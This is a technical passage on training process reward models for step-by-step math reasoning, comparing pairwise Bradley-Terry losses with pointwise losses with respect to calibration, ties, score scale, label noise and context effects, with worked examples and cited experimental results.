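Suppose a PRM gives a correct next step a score of 2 and an incorrect one a score of 1 after one prefix, and scores of 7 and 6 after another. Both pairs have a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31. If every training pair compares two steps after the same prefix, adding 5 to all the scores after one prefix changes no margin, so training can't correct such a shift.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that with enough comparisons, and under some smoothness assumptions, a neural network trained with a Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. Their theorem allows pairs that compare answers to different prompts. If every pair compares answers to the same prompt, the constant can be different for each prompt. Likewise, if step scores are compared only between steps that follow the same prefix,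 the constant can be different for each prefix.

The constant doesn't affect a search that chooses among next steps after the same prefix. But in the example, the wrong step after the second prefix scores 6 and the correct step after the first scores only 2, so a best-of-N procedure that compares minimum scores could prefer a flawed solution. Adding up scores is worse, because an extra 5 per step adds 50 points to a ten-step solution and 25 to a five-step solution, whatever the steps contain. Many reinforcement learning algorithms subtract the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem, but this doesn't remove the constants, because those solutions have different prefixes.

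Normalizing the scores removes the constant. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual convention for the Plackett-Luce model: exponentiate the scores and divide by their sum. Scores of 2 and 1 then become 0.73 and 0.27, and so do 7 and 6. However, a step's normalized score depends on the steps it is compared with. Two excellent steps with equal scores get 0.5 each, while a wrong step with no alternatives gets 1.

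Pairs that join different prefixes are a better remedy for step scores. The labels 1 and 0 mean the same thing everywhere, so any correct step can be paired with any incorrect one, even from another problem. Take two groups of steps, of which shares *q*₁ and *q*₂ are correct. Among mixed pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect step, the best margin is

$$m = \log\frac{q_1(1-q_2)}{q_2(1-q_1)} = \log\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} - \log\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}.$$

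For shares of 0.9 and 0.5, the difference in log-odds is 2.20. Each group's score is then its log-odds plus a constant that is the same for the whole dataset, so a single threshold can account for it.

Sun and colleagues recommend pairs across prompts for a different reason. They assume annotators make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more in quality, and answers to different prompts usually do. In one of their examples, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the variance in average quality between prompts were three times the variance within a prompt, the same formula would give 77.8% for pairs across prompts. In their simulations, training on such pairs produced better reward models, especially when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality. But the simulations tested how well the models chose among answers to one prompt at a time, so they don't show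 whether scores became comparable between prompts.

The label gap escapes the problem, since both of its scores belong to the same step and any offset cancels.

### Calibration

A Bradley-Terry model can be well calibrated when comparing steps but poorly calibrated when its scores are read as probabilities for single steps. If two steps score 2 and 1, or 7 and 6, the model predicts that the first wins 73% of the time, which may be right in both cases. But applying a sigmoid to the first step's score gives 0.88 in one case and 0.999 in the other, and neither has to match how often steps with that score are correct.

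Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured this on answers to questions with known solutions. They applied the sigmoid to the scores from a scorer trained on 26 million preference pairs. It predicted a 0.90 chance of a correct answer where the true rate was 0.47. Its expected calibration error, the average distance between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.455.

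A constant shift in the scores explains part of this, since subtracting 2.3 from every score turns a predicted probability of 0.90 into 0.47. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a scale factor and a constant offset on 100 labelled answers, which reduced the calibration error to 0.073. Such a fit can't change the order of the scores, though, and a correct answer outranked an incorrect one only 71% of the time. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0 or 1 outcome, was still 0.217. Predicting 0.47 for every answer would give about 0.249, so the scores contained little information about whether a given answer was correct.

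The same scorer did very well at the task it was trained for, with 95.1% accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs. The loss is probably not the only reason for the contrast, because people's preferences reflect style and other qualities as well as correctness.

The results for steps are much better, but they come from different scorers. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a 26-billion-parameter "decision model", built by their company, FuturixAI, to estimate the probability that each step was correct given the steps before it, without generating any text. They compared it with an ordinary language model on the same 27-billion-parameter backbone and with the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, using the 16,548 labelled steps in ProcessBench.

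| Scorer | Calibration labels | Calibration error | Brier score | Correct step outranks incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 0 | 0.211 | 0.122 | 94.0% |
| Ordinary language model | 100 | 0.015 | 0.058 | 94.0% |
| Qwen PRM | 100 | 0.012 | 0.051 | 95.4% |
| Decision model | 0 | 0.073 | 0.051 | 97.2% |
| Decision model | 100 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 97.2% |

With 100 labels, all three scorers were well calibrated. The decision model had the best Brier score because it ordered the steps better, which its size may partly explain. None of the three learned from preferences between steps, so the table doesn't show how well a PRM trained on pairs could be calibrated.

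In theory, the label gap is calibrated without extra fitting because its loss is binary cross-entropy. This holds only for data like the training data. When Agnihotri and Kapoor used their calibrated model on problems that a smaller model mostly failed, its average prediction was 0.28, but the true rate was 0.17. Harder problems could distort a label gap in the same way.

### Ties and degrees

The loss only pairs a correct step with an incorrect one, so it never directly compares two steps with the same label. When 73% of steps are correct, as in PRM800K, two steps drawn at random have the same label 61% of the time. Inverted-label training excludes no pairs for this reason, because it pairs each step only with itself, under the opposite label.

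Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, keep tied pairs by giving them a target of one half. With *Z* as the target and *m* as the margin, the loss is

$$L = -Z\log\sigma(m) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(-m).$$

*Z* is 1 for an ordinary preference and 0.5 for a tie. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, at a margin of 0. At a margin of 2, the gradient with respect to the margin is σ(2) − 0.5 = 0.38, so gradient descent moves the scores closer together.

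To test this, they trained two small language models on 32,768 pairs of chatbot answers and varied the share of ties. A larger reward model provided the labels. The accuracies on held-out pairs were:

| Share of tied pairs | Llama, 1B | Gemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2 | 93.6 |
| 25% | 93.4 | 94.7 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 95.3 |
| 75% | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| 100% | 34.3 | 48.1 |

Replacing some ordinary pairs with ties raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points but gave no consistent gain on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. Training on ties alone failed because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving everything the same score.

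Two correct steps can be labeled a tie and still get different scores if the labels are uncertain. For groups with shares *q*₁ and *q*₂ of correct steps, the average target over all pairs is ½(1 + *q*₁ − *q*₂), the same as in OmegaPRM. With shares of 0.9 and 0.5, the target is 0.7, and a score margin of 0.85 minimizes the loss. Dropping the ties would raise that margin to 2.20. Ties therefore shrink the score differences but keep the order.

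The severity of an error is harder to recover. A dropped minus sign and a proof that assumes its own conclusion are both labeled 0, and when either is paired with a correct step, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Pairs with inverted labels have the same problem, because the label contains no information about severity.

Some annotators of chatbot answers do record degrees, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". A simple way to use them is to require a larger margin for stronger preferences, as Meta did for its Llama 2 models with required margins of 0 to 3. PQM's constant ζ works similarly, except that it is the same for every incorrect step. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose such numbers by hand, and propose to learn them. Their method places thresholds on the margin between two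 answers. If ζ*ₖ* is the threshold above level *k*, then

$$P(\text{level above } k) = \sigma(m - \zeta_k).$$

Suppose the thresholds for seven levels are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the margin is 2. The model gives "significantly better" a probability of 27%, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 20% and "about equal" 11%, with the rest spread over the three levels of "worse". The loss is the negative log probability of the level the annotator chose. If the annotator chose "slightly better", training lowers the margin towards 1, the middle of that level's range, whereas a Bradley-Terry loss would raise it further.

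Afsharrad and colleagues compared this with three hand-tuned methods, using three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact level of preference strength 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best figures for the hand-tuned methods, with thresholds fitted to their finished scores, were 16.1% and 48.7%.

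Applying this to PRMs requires step labels with degrees. PRM800K's annotators marked steps as positive, neutral or negative, so a positive step paired with a negative one could count as a strong preference, and a positive step paired with a neutral one as a slight preference. These degrees would reflect usefulness more than the size of an error, since neutral steps are valid.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns the levels to single answers instead. The model gives each answer a probability distribution over a fixed range of ratings, and the chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. The ratings can still shift within that range, since 8 and 7 fit a preference as well as 3 and 2. The researchers therefore add labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", which confine most of an answer's probability to one part of the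 range. These labels are meant to tie the ratings to absolute quality, which a user needs to set a threshold for accepting an answer. They changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points, so they hardly affected the order.

### Scale

If a model orders every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by a number above 1 lowers the loss. The loss on a pair is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Afsharrad and colleagues prove the same for their ordinal losses when scores and thresholds are scaled together, and conclude that no finite solution minimizes the loss.

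Disagreement in the data stops the margin from growing. If the model can't tell 100 pairs apart and one of them contradicts the other 99, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 99 ≈ 4.6. But a PRM that has memorized its training steps can tell the pairs apart, so no such disagreement limits its margins, whether or not the pairs have inverted labels. The size of its scores then depends on how long training lasts and how strongly the developers regularize it.

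Large margins are also imprecise. Moving a predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the margin by 0.04, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues find the same effect in their error bound and recommend comparing items whose rewards are fairly close, which helps to measure the size of the difference. This conflicts with their argument for comparing items across prompts, which is that those items are further apart and so annotators are more likely to get the direction of the difference right.

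The tie experiment shows that the scale of a model's scores can be badly wrong without affecting its accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured the cross-entropy between each model's predicted preferences and the probabilities that generated the labels. Predicting 50% for every pair gives 0.69. The Gemma model trained without ties did far worse, at 6.48, even though it chose the better answer 93.6% of the time. With 25% to 75% ties, its cross-entropy was about 0.6.

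A penalty on large margins keeps them finite. Adding 0.01*m*² to the loss of a perfectly consistent pair stops its margin *m* at about 2.8. Replacing the target of 1 with 0.95 stops it at 2.94. Afsharrad and colleagues instead penalize the squares of their thresholds. This limits the margins for the middle levels of preference strength, but the top level has no upper threshold, so a larger margin still lowers the loss there. Binary labels have only a top level, so penalizing the margins is more useful for PRMs.

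The lack of a fixed scale also makes some comparisons misleading. Afsharrad and colleagues report that when their model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the average margin was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Dividing all the ordinary model's scores by 8 would have reduced its average margin to 0.48 without correcting any errors. The drop in errors from 433 to 282 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on scale.

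### Label errors

A wrong label reverses an inverted-label pair, so that training prefers the step with the wrong label. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, a group in which a share *q* of steps is truly correct has an observed share of

$$q' = (1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon(1-q).$$

If labels flip at random with probability ε = 0.1, steps that are certainly correct are labeled correct 90% of the time, so their best label gap is log 9 = 2.20. For steps that are certainly wrong, it is −2.20. Random flips therefore shrink the gaps but preserve their order, and a gap of zero stays zero.

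Real label errors are rarely so even. In the earlier example of hard labels from eight completions, a wrong step from which the model recovers 10% of the time has a 57% chance of being labeled 1. The best label gap for such a step is log(0.57/0.43) = 0.28, so an ideally trained PRM would accept it at the usual threshold.

Pairs of different steps are reversed less often, but this gives them no advantage in the ideal scores. If 10% of the steps with each label are mislabelled, a pair is reversed only when both of its labels are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. In another 18% of pairs, the two steps are really both correct or both incorrect. Correct pairs therefore outnumber reversed ones by 81 to 1, so the best margin between a truly correct step and a truly incorrect one is log 81 = 4.39. This is exactly the distance between label gaps of 2.20 and −2.20.

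Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose changing the loss. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(*m*) + ℓ(−*m*) is a constant *K*. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(*m*) = σ(−*m*), is an example with *K* = 1. If a share ε of preferences is reversed at random, the average loss at margin *m* becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon K.$$

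At a 10% error rate, the expected loss is 0.8ℓ(*m*) + 0.1. The errors only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones. The logistic loss lacks this property.

The two losses differ most on pairs that the model ranks strongly against the label. At a margin of −5, the gradient is 0.993 for the logistic loss and 0.007 for the sigmoid loss. With the sigmoid loss, such a pair has almost no effect on training, as if it were mislabelled. This helps if the label is wrong, but if it is right, the model barely learns from its most confident error. PRISM has the same weakness when it computes margins from probabilities.

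Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. They flipped a share of the 10,000 training labels, and the table shows the resulting accuracy on test pairs.

| Loss | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 89.8 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 68.8 |
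| Ramp | 92.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 | 82.2 | 70.8 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 61.6 |

Every loss except the logistic loss is symmetric, but symmetry alone doesn't make a loss good. The unhinged loss, 1 − *m*, starts 12 points behind the logistic loss and overtakes it only when the error rate reaches 20%.

The effect was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on preferences between chatbot answers. On the UltraFeedback dataset, a judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers 60.3% of the time after ordinary DPO and 63.3% with the sigmoid loss. With 40% of labels flipped, the rates were 55.5% and 60.7%. The sigmoid loss therefore led by 3.0 points before any labels were flipped, more than half of its 5.2-point lead afterward, though the original labels surely contained some errors.

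The proof assumes that each error rate is below one half and that errors don't depend on the particular item. Labels from sampled completions can violate both conditions, since 57% of wrong steps are mislabeled, and some are much more likely to be mislabeled than others.

Symmetric losses have a more basic drawback for inverted-label pairs, because they preserve only whether a step is more likely correct than not and lose the graded score. The average sigmoid loss, for example, keeps falling as the label gap grows, whether 60% or 99% of a group's labels are 1, so the ideal gap is infinite in both cases. Nishimori and colleagues prove that symmetric losses preserve the order of the items being compared, but in an inverted-label pair those items are the two labels of one step, so their order shows only which label is more likely. Symmetric losses are better suited to pairs of different steps.

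### When the right order is enough

Adding a constant to all scores that share a prefix, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change which answer to a prompt scores highest. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) build on this in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* to argue that the Bradley-Terry model is unnecessary. A reward model used to choose the best answer needs only what they call order consistency, which means that for any two items, the one with the higher true reward has the higher score. Any increasing function of the true reward satisfies this, even if it predicts preference probabilities poorly.

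They then replace the Bradley-Terry model with a classifier trained to predict 1 for the preferred answer in each pair and 0 for the other, ignoring which answers were paired. The classifier's logit serves as the reward. If the classifier gets both answers in a pair right, their logits have opposite signs and are in the right order. A classifier that errs on 5% of preferred answers and 5% of rejected ones can therefore misorder at most 10% of pairs. It often misorders fewer, because two logits can be in the right order even when they have the same sign.

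A classifier trained on comparisons within a prompt can misrank answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers with true rewards of 5 and 4, and another has answers with rewards of 1 and 0. The better answer in each pair wins 73% of the time, so the ideal classifier gives it a logit of 1 and the worse answer a logit of −1. It then ranks the answer worth 1 above the answer worth 4. Step labels avoid this problem because annotators mark each step as correct or incorrect without comparing it to another. A PRM trained with cross-entropy is the classifier that Sun and colleagues recommend, with more suitable labels than theirs.

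Sun and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is weak when labels are noisy. It requires the model's predictions to match nearly all the annotations, but if annotators err at random 10% of the time, no model can match more than 90% of them on new data. The experiments are more informative. Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 of them, covering six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used an existing reward model instead of human annotators, which let them set the error rate between 5% and 38%. They trained small networks on fixed text embeddings with each loss, and also trained a classifier based on decision trees. Each trained model then chose the best of 500 answers, and the existing reward model graded the choice.

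The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their lead grew as label errors became more common. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With annotator skill held fixed, the classifiers stayed ahead as the number of annotations varied from 5,000 to 40,000.

This is good evidence that pairs aren't essential for ranking answers to the same prompt, but weaker evidence about PRMs, which usually involve fine-tuning a whole language model on steps. The simulated annotators also made most of their errors on answers of similar quality, whereas step labels are often wrong because a mistake is hard to spot or because the model completing the solution corrects it.

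### Uses of step scores that need more than order

Even best-of-N can depend on the sizes of the step scores, not just their order, because it has to combine them into a score for each solution. Suppose solution A has step scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and solution B has 0.7 and 0.7. B has the larger product, 0.49 to 0.45. Changing 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.60, 0.72 and 0.95 keeps the steps in the same order, but A now has the larger product, 0.57 to 0.52. The ranking by minimum step score doesn't change, since any increasing function leaves B's minimum above A's. Products, sums, averages and majority votes weighted by the scores all depend on their sizes.

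Finding the first error requires a threshold that works for every problem. A small labelled set is enough to choose one if the scores share a scale, but no single threshold works if the scores are shifted by a different amount after each prefix. Deciding whether to trust a solution or draw more samples requires calibrated probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, whether the shift and scale of the rewards matter depends on the algorithm. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, under the common objective that penalizes distance from the starting policy, a reward that ranks whole answers correctly is enough to improve on that policy. Their result doesn't guarantee the best possible policy or cover rewards that add up step scores. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the average reward of all solutions to the same problem, which removes the shift of whole-solution rewards. Its original form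 also divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which removes their scale. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out the division, so the scale of their rewards mattered.

They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of several rewards, keeping all other settings the same. The calibration errors were measured on the solutions the model wrote during training.

| Reward | Calibration error | MATH500 accuracy |
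|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2 |
| Random | – | 72.8 |
| Ordinary language model | 0.141 | 75.5 |
| Decision model | 0.074 | 76.8 |
| Answer checks | – | 76.9 |

The decision model had about half the calibration error of the ordinary language model and ordered solutions slightly better, but the 1.3-point difference between the resulting policies is within the noise of a single run. One reason the difference is small is that 57% of the groups of eight solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so they had no correct solutions to distinguish from incorrect ones.

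On problems that the policy mostly failed, the size of the rewards may have mattered more. For these problems, the decision model's reward combined the estimated chance of a correct final answer with partial credit for the steps before the first error. Correct solutions received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, compared with 1 and 0 from answer checks, so the gap between them was about a third as large. Partial credit accounts for some of this reduction by design. After 50 training steps, the policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% with answer checks, a difference that could be due to chance.

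## When training on pairs beats training on single labels

Pairwise and pointwise training have each performed better in some published comparisons. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee and colleagues look for the reason by mathematically analyzing data that could be used for either. The rewards in this data are numbers, such as success rates from sampled completions, and they examine whether a model should learn the numbers or the differences between them.

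### The setting

The data consist of contexts and, for each context, several actions with a noisy reward. For a PRM, the context *x* is a prefix, an action *a* is a possible next step, and the reward *r* could be the share of completions from that step that succeed. There are *N*ₓ contexts with *N*ₐ actions each, so *N* = *N*ₓ*N*ₐ rewards in total. A model *f* can learn from them by minimizing the average of either

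$$\big(f(x,a)-r\big)^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Big(\big[f(x,a)-f(x,a')\big]-\big[r-r'\big]\Big)^2,$$

where *a* and *a*′ are two actions in the same context. The first is a pointwise loss and the second a pairwise one.

The central assumption is that the true average reward has two parts:

$$r^*(x,a) = f^*(x,a) + b^*(x).$$

The model must be able to represent *f*\*, but *b*\* can be any function of the context, even one the model can't represent. With success rates, *b*\* would mostly be the difficulty of the problem. Because *b*\* is the same for all next steps after a prefix, it doesn't affect which of them is best, and subtracting one step's reward from another's cancels it.

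### An example in which single rewards give the wrong order

Suppose one prefix comes from an easy problem and another from a hard problem, and a good next step is worth 0.2 more than a bad one after either prefix.

| Prefix | Reward of a good step | Reward of a bad step | Steps in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 good, 3 bad |
| Hard problem | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 good, 1 bad |

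Let the model see only whether a step is good or bad. Pointwise regression then gives each kind of step its average reward:

$$\text{good: } \frac{0.9+3(0.3)}{4} = 0.45, \qquad \text{bad: } \frac{3(0.7)+0.1}{4} = 0.55.$$

Bad steps score higher because most of them belong to the easy problem, and collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't fix this. The best scores with the correct gap, 0.6 and 0.4, have an average squared error of 0.09, while the reversed scores have 0.0675, so minimizing the pointwise loss gives the wrong order. Regression on differences finds the true gap of 0.2 because it compares 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.3 with 0.1.

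Let *p* be the share of good steps in the easy context and 1 − *p* their share in the hard one. If the true gap is Δ and the easy context adds *B* to every reward, the pointwise gap is

$$\Delta - (1-2p)B.$$

Here *p* = 0.25 and *B* = 0.6, so the pointwise gap is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. With equal numbers of good and bad steps in each context, *p* is 0.5 and the pointwise gap is correct. If good steps are more common on the easy problem, as one would normally expect, the order is right but the gap is too large. For example, *p* = 0.75 gives a gap of 0.5. The order reverses only if easy problems contribute mostly bad steps, which could happen when developers deliberately collect mistakes on problems that a model usually solves.

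Training on pairs also has an advantage only when the model can't fully tell the contexts apart. A PRM takes the problem as input and can learn a good deal about its difficulty. If it learned *b*\* completely, pointwise training would also find the right gap, so the pairwise loss helps only with the part of *b*\* that the PRM doesn't learn.

### What differencing gains

For their first theorem, Lee and colleagues let the model choose from *K* candidate scoring functions. The candidates' scores are at most *F* in size, the rewards are at most *R*, and the noise has variance σ². The theorem bounds the mean squared error of the scores after removing each context's average error, since only errors in the gaps between actions affect which action the model picks. Up to constant factors, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds are

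$$\text{pointwise: } \varepsilon + \Big(\frac{F^2+FR}{N_x}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big)\log\frac{K}{\delta}, \qquad \text{differences: } \Big(\frac{F^2}{N_x}+\frac{\sigma^2+FR}{N}\Big)\log\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

The important term is ε, the mean squared error of the best candidate at predicting the rewards themselves. It comes from the part of *b*\* that no candidate can represent, so more data doesn't reduce it. The bound for regression on differences doesn't have this term. It also divides *FR* by the number of rewards instead of the number of contexts, which makes the *FR* term eight times smaller when each prefix has eight steps. Both bounds include *F*²/*N*ₓ, so sampling more steps after the same prefixes can't fully replace sampling more prefixes.

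A second result bounds how much reward is lost when errors in the gaps lead to bad choices. If γ is the root mean squared error of the gaps, always picking the highest-scoring action loses at most 2√(*C* − 1) γ in average reward. *C* is large when the model that generated the data rarely produced some of the actions that might be picked. If every action that might be picked had at least a 10% chance of being sampled, *C* is at most 10 and the loss is at most 6γ.

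These are upper bounds, so the extra ε alone doesn't show that pointwise regression ever fails. Lee and colleagues therefore construct a case like the example above, where *p* is 0.25 and the choice is between two candidates, one with the right order and one with the wrong order. With 100 contexts, pointwise regression selects the wrong candidate with a probability of at least 99.98%. It then picks the worse action every time, which loses one eighth of the maximum reward. With at least two actions per context, the probability that differencing fails is at most (5/8)¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

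### What differencing loses

Now suppose that the context adds nothing and a single prefix has two kinds of next step. An ordinary step has an average reward of θ and a stronger step has 2θ, and the model knows this pattern but not the value of θ. Only 1% of the sampled steps are stronger steps. Pointwise regression learns about θ from every sample, because every step's average reward depends on θ. The difference in reward between two ordinary steps is only noise, and only about 2% of pairs contain one step of each kind. With many samples, the variance of the estimate of θ is about 100 times larger when the model learns from differences than when it learns from individual rewards.

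Lee and colleagues use this case to illustrate their second theorem, about models that score an action with a weighted sum of *d* features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the noise terms are

$$\text{pointwise: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2}, \qquad \text{differences: } \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}.$$

The pointwise bound also contains ε and several related terms, which are all zero if the model can represent the rewards exactly. *d*_C is the number of feature directions that vary within contexts, so it is never larger than *d*. The constant α₀ measures how far the most extreme features lie from typical ones, and α_C measures the same for differences between features. In the case with the rare step, α₀ is about 2 and α_C is about 7.

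When the model can represent the rewards exactly, pointwise training has the advantage in the leading term, because a sharper version of its bound replaces *d* with a number no larger than *d*_C. Without that sharper version, the formulas seem to favour differencing in this term, since *d*_C ≤ *d*. Differencing avoids bias from a context effect that the model can't learn, but it adds variance by throwing away the absolute rewards.

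Making pairs can discard many of the labels in PRM data. The 26,000 same-prefix pairs that PRISM takes from PRM800K contain at most 52,000 of the dataset's roughly 800,000 labeled steps. Before making pairs, Guan and colleagues drop every problem whose sampled solutions are all correct or all incorrect. A pointwise loss could use the discarded labels.

### Three experiments

In a simulation with 200 contexts and eight sampled actions in each, Lee and colleagues varied the two effects separately. An action's value depended on one feature with two settings. In each context, the data were skewed towards one setting, whether or not it was the better one. The table shows the average reward lost by pointwise regression minus the average lost by differencing, so a positive number means differencing lost less. The context effect is measured relative to the typical size of the true signal.

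| Share of samples with the less common setting | No context effect | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.198 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Perfect choices would earn about 0.84 more than random ones. Differencing was therefore no better than guessing when the data never contained both settings in the same context. With only 2% of samples from the less common setting, differencing had almost no disadvantage left and a large possible advantage. In the last row, both settings were equally common in every context, and the context effect hardly mattered.

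The second experiment used real language-model responses. Three existing reward models graded 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained linear scorers on fixed text features from 800 of the prompts and used them to choose among the responses to the other 200. With 64 or more graded responses per prompt, scorers trained with differencing chose better responses under all three reward models. At 512 responses, differencing reduced the lost reward by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. PRM datasets rarely have close to 64 alternatives after one prefix (*rStar-Math* tries eight). A fine-tuned PRM can also learn more about the context than a linear scorer on fixed features.

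The third experiment is the closest to step scoring. It repeats the *rStar-Math* comparison on a small scale, with competition problems and step values from a tree search. A pointwise scorer learned the values with squared error, and a pairwise scorer learned preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. Both trained on the same steps, a control that the original ablation lacked. When the scorers guided a search on 100 test problems, the pairwise scorer solved 16 and the pointwise scorer solved 15. With small neural networks instead of linear scorers, the pairwise scorer solved 13 and the pointwise scorer solved 10. Each result has a standard error of 3 to 4 problems, and each scorer guided only one search run, so the experiment can't establish an advantage for either loss.

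### From numerical rewards to binary step labels

The theorems cover squared losses on numerical rewards. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry model and its logistic loss, which most PRMs trained on pairs use.

Part of the argument does carry over. Suppose the label of each step is 0 or 1, and the log-odds of a 1 are *f*\*(*x*, *a*) + *b*\*(*x*). If exactly one of two steps after the same prefix has label 1, the probability that it is the first step is

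$$\sigma\big(f^*(x,a)-f^*(x,a')\big),$$

by the formula for mixed pairs in the previous section. The context effect cancels again, but now it has to be additive in log-odds instead of in the reward. The numbers in the example happen to satisfy both conditions. If 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 are the chances of a label of 1, the gap in log-odds is 1.35 after both prefixes. The Bradley-Terry loss on pairs with different labels would find this gap, while cross-entropy would again give good steps 0.45 and bad steps 0.55. This settles what each loss converges to with unlimited data, but not how much data each one needs.

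Real success rates probably aren't additive on either scale. A clever substitution might raise the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 on a hard problem, but it can add at most 0.02 on an easy problem that a model already solves 98% of the time. The substitution's value therefore depends on the context, and subtraction doesn't remove that dependence. Lee and colleagues leave testing the assumption on language models to future work.

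Inverted-label pairs don't get this benefit, because they never compare two steps. The label gap cancels any offset that its two scores share, but not the effect of an easy problem on the label itself. In the example, the label gap would be log(0.45/0.55) = −0.20 for good steps and +0.20 for bad ones, so bad steps would score higher, as they do with cross-entropy. Label gaps are comparable across problems because they have a fixed relation to the probability of a label, and for the same reason they include the context effect.

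### Why the published comparisons may disagree

No published comparison of PRM losses has measured the part of its labels that depends only on context, so applying the theory to these comparisons is a matter of interpretation.

One likely cause is the source of the labels. A human annotator would mark "3x = 15" as correct whether the rest of the problem was easy or hard. The success rate of sampled completions depends heavily on how hard the remaining work is, so a pairwise loss should help more with labels based on it. The CPMI experiments of Lee, Hong and Lee fit this explanation. PQM's ranking loss improved error location much more with labels from sampled completions than with CPMI labels, which measure the change a step makes and so already remove much of the effect of the problem's difficulty. The fit is imperfect because PQM compares steps with different prefixes.

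Whether pairs do better also depends on the test. Training on pairs did worse than training on soft labels in OmegaPRM's test on single steps, which requires an absolute score for each step. It did slightly better than regression in *rStar-Math*'s search, which largely involves choosing among steps that follow the same prefix.

In the example, pointwise regression found the correct gap when each context had as many good steps as bad ones. This may explain why cross-entropy roughly matched DPO in some of the tests of implicit PRMs with balanced data.

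PRISM's comparison is harder to explain this way. It used the same matched, human-labelled steps for both losses, so neither an imbalance within prefixes nor the difficulty of the remaining work should have hurt the pointwise loss much. Yet the model trained with the pairwise loss accepted fewer incorrect steps. A shift in the scores could explain that, but a simulation in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that used two identical networks and the same pairs also favoured the pairwise loss when the two items were close in quality. Lee and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this kind of advantage, if it is real.

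### Training with both losses

A developer can combine both kinds of training. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a step scorer with squared error on values from a tree search, then continued with a pairwise hinge loss on next steps after the same prefix. They tested the scorer in a beam search that tries five next steps for each partial solution and keeps either one or three partial solutions. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on a harder set of Chinese college-entrance problems.

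| Scorer's training | GSM8K, one kept | GSM8K, three kept | Entrance exam, one kept | Entrance exam, three kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 85.9 | 86.5 | 54.6 | 55.3 |
| Squared error only | 85.4 | 85.2 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Pairwise loss only | 83.8 | 82.1 | 52.2 | 45.7 |

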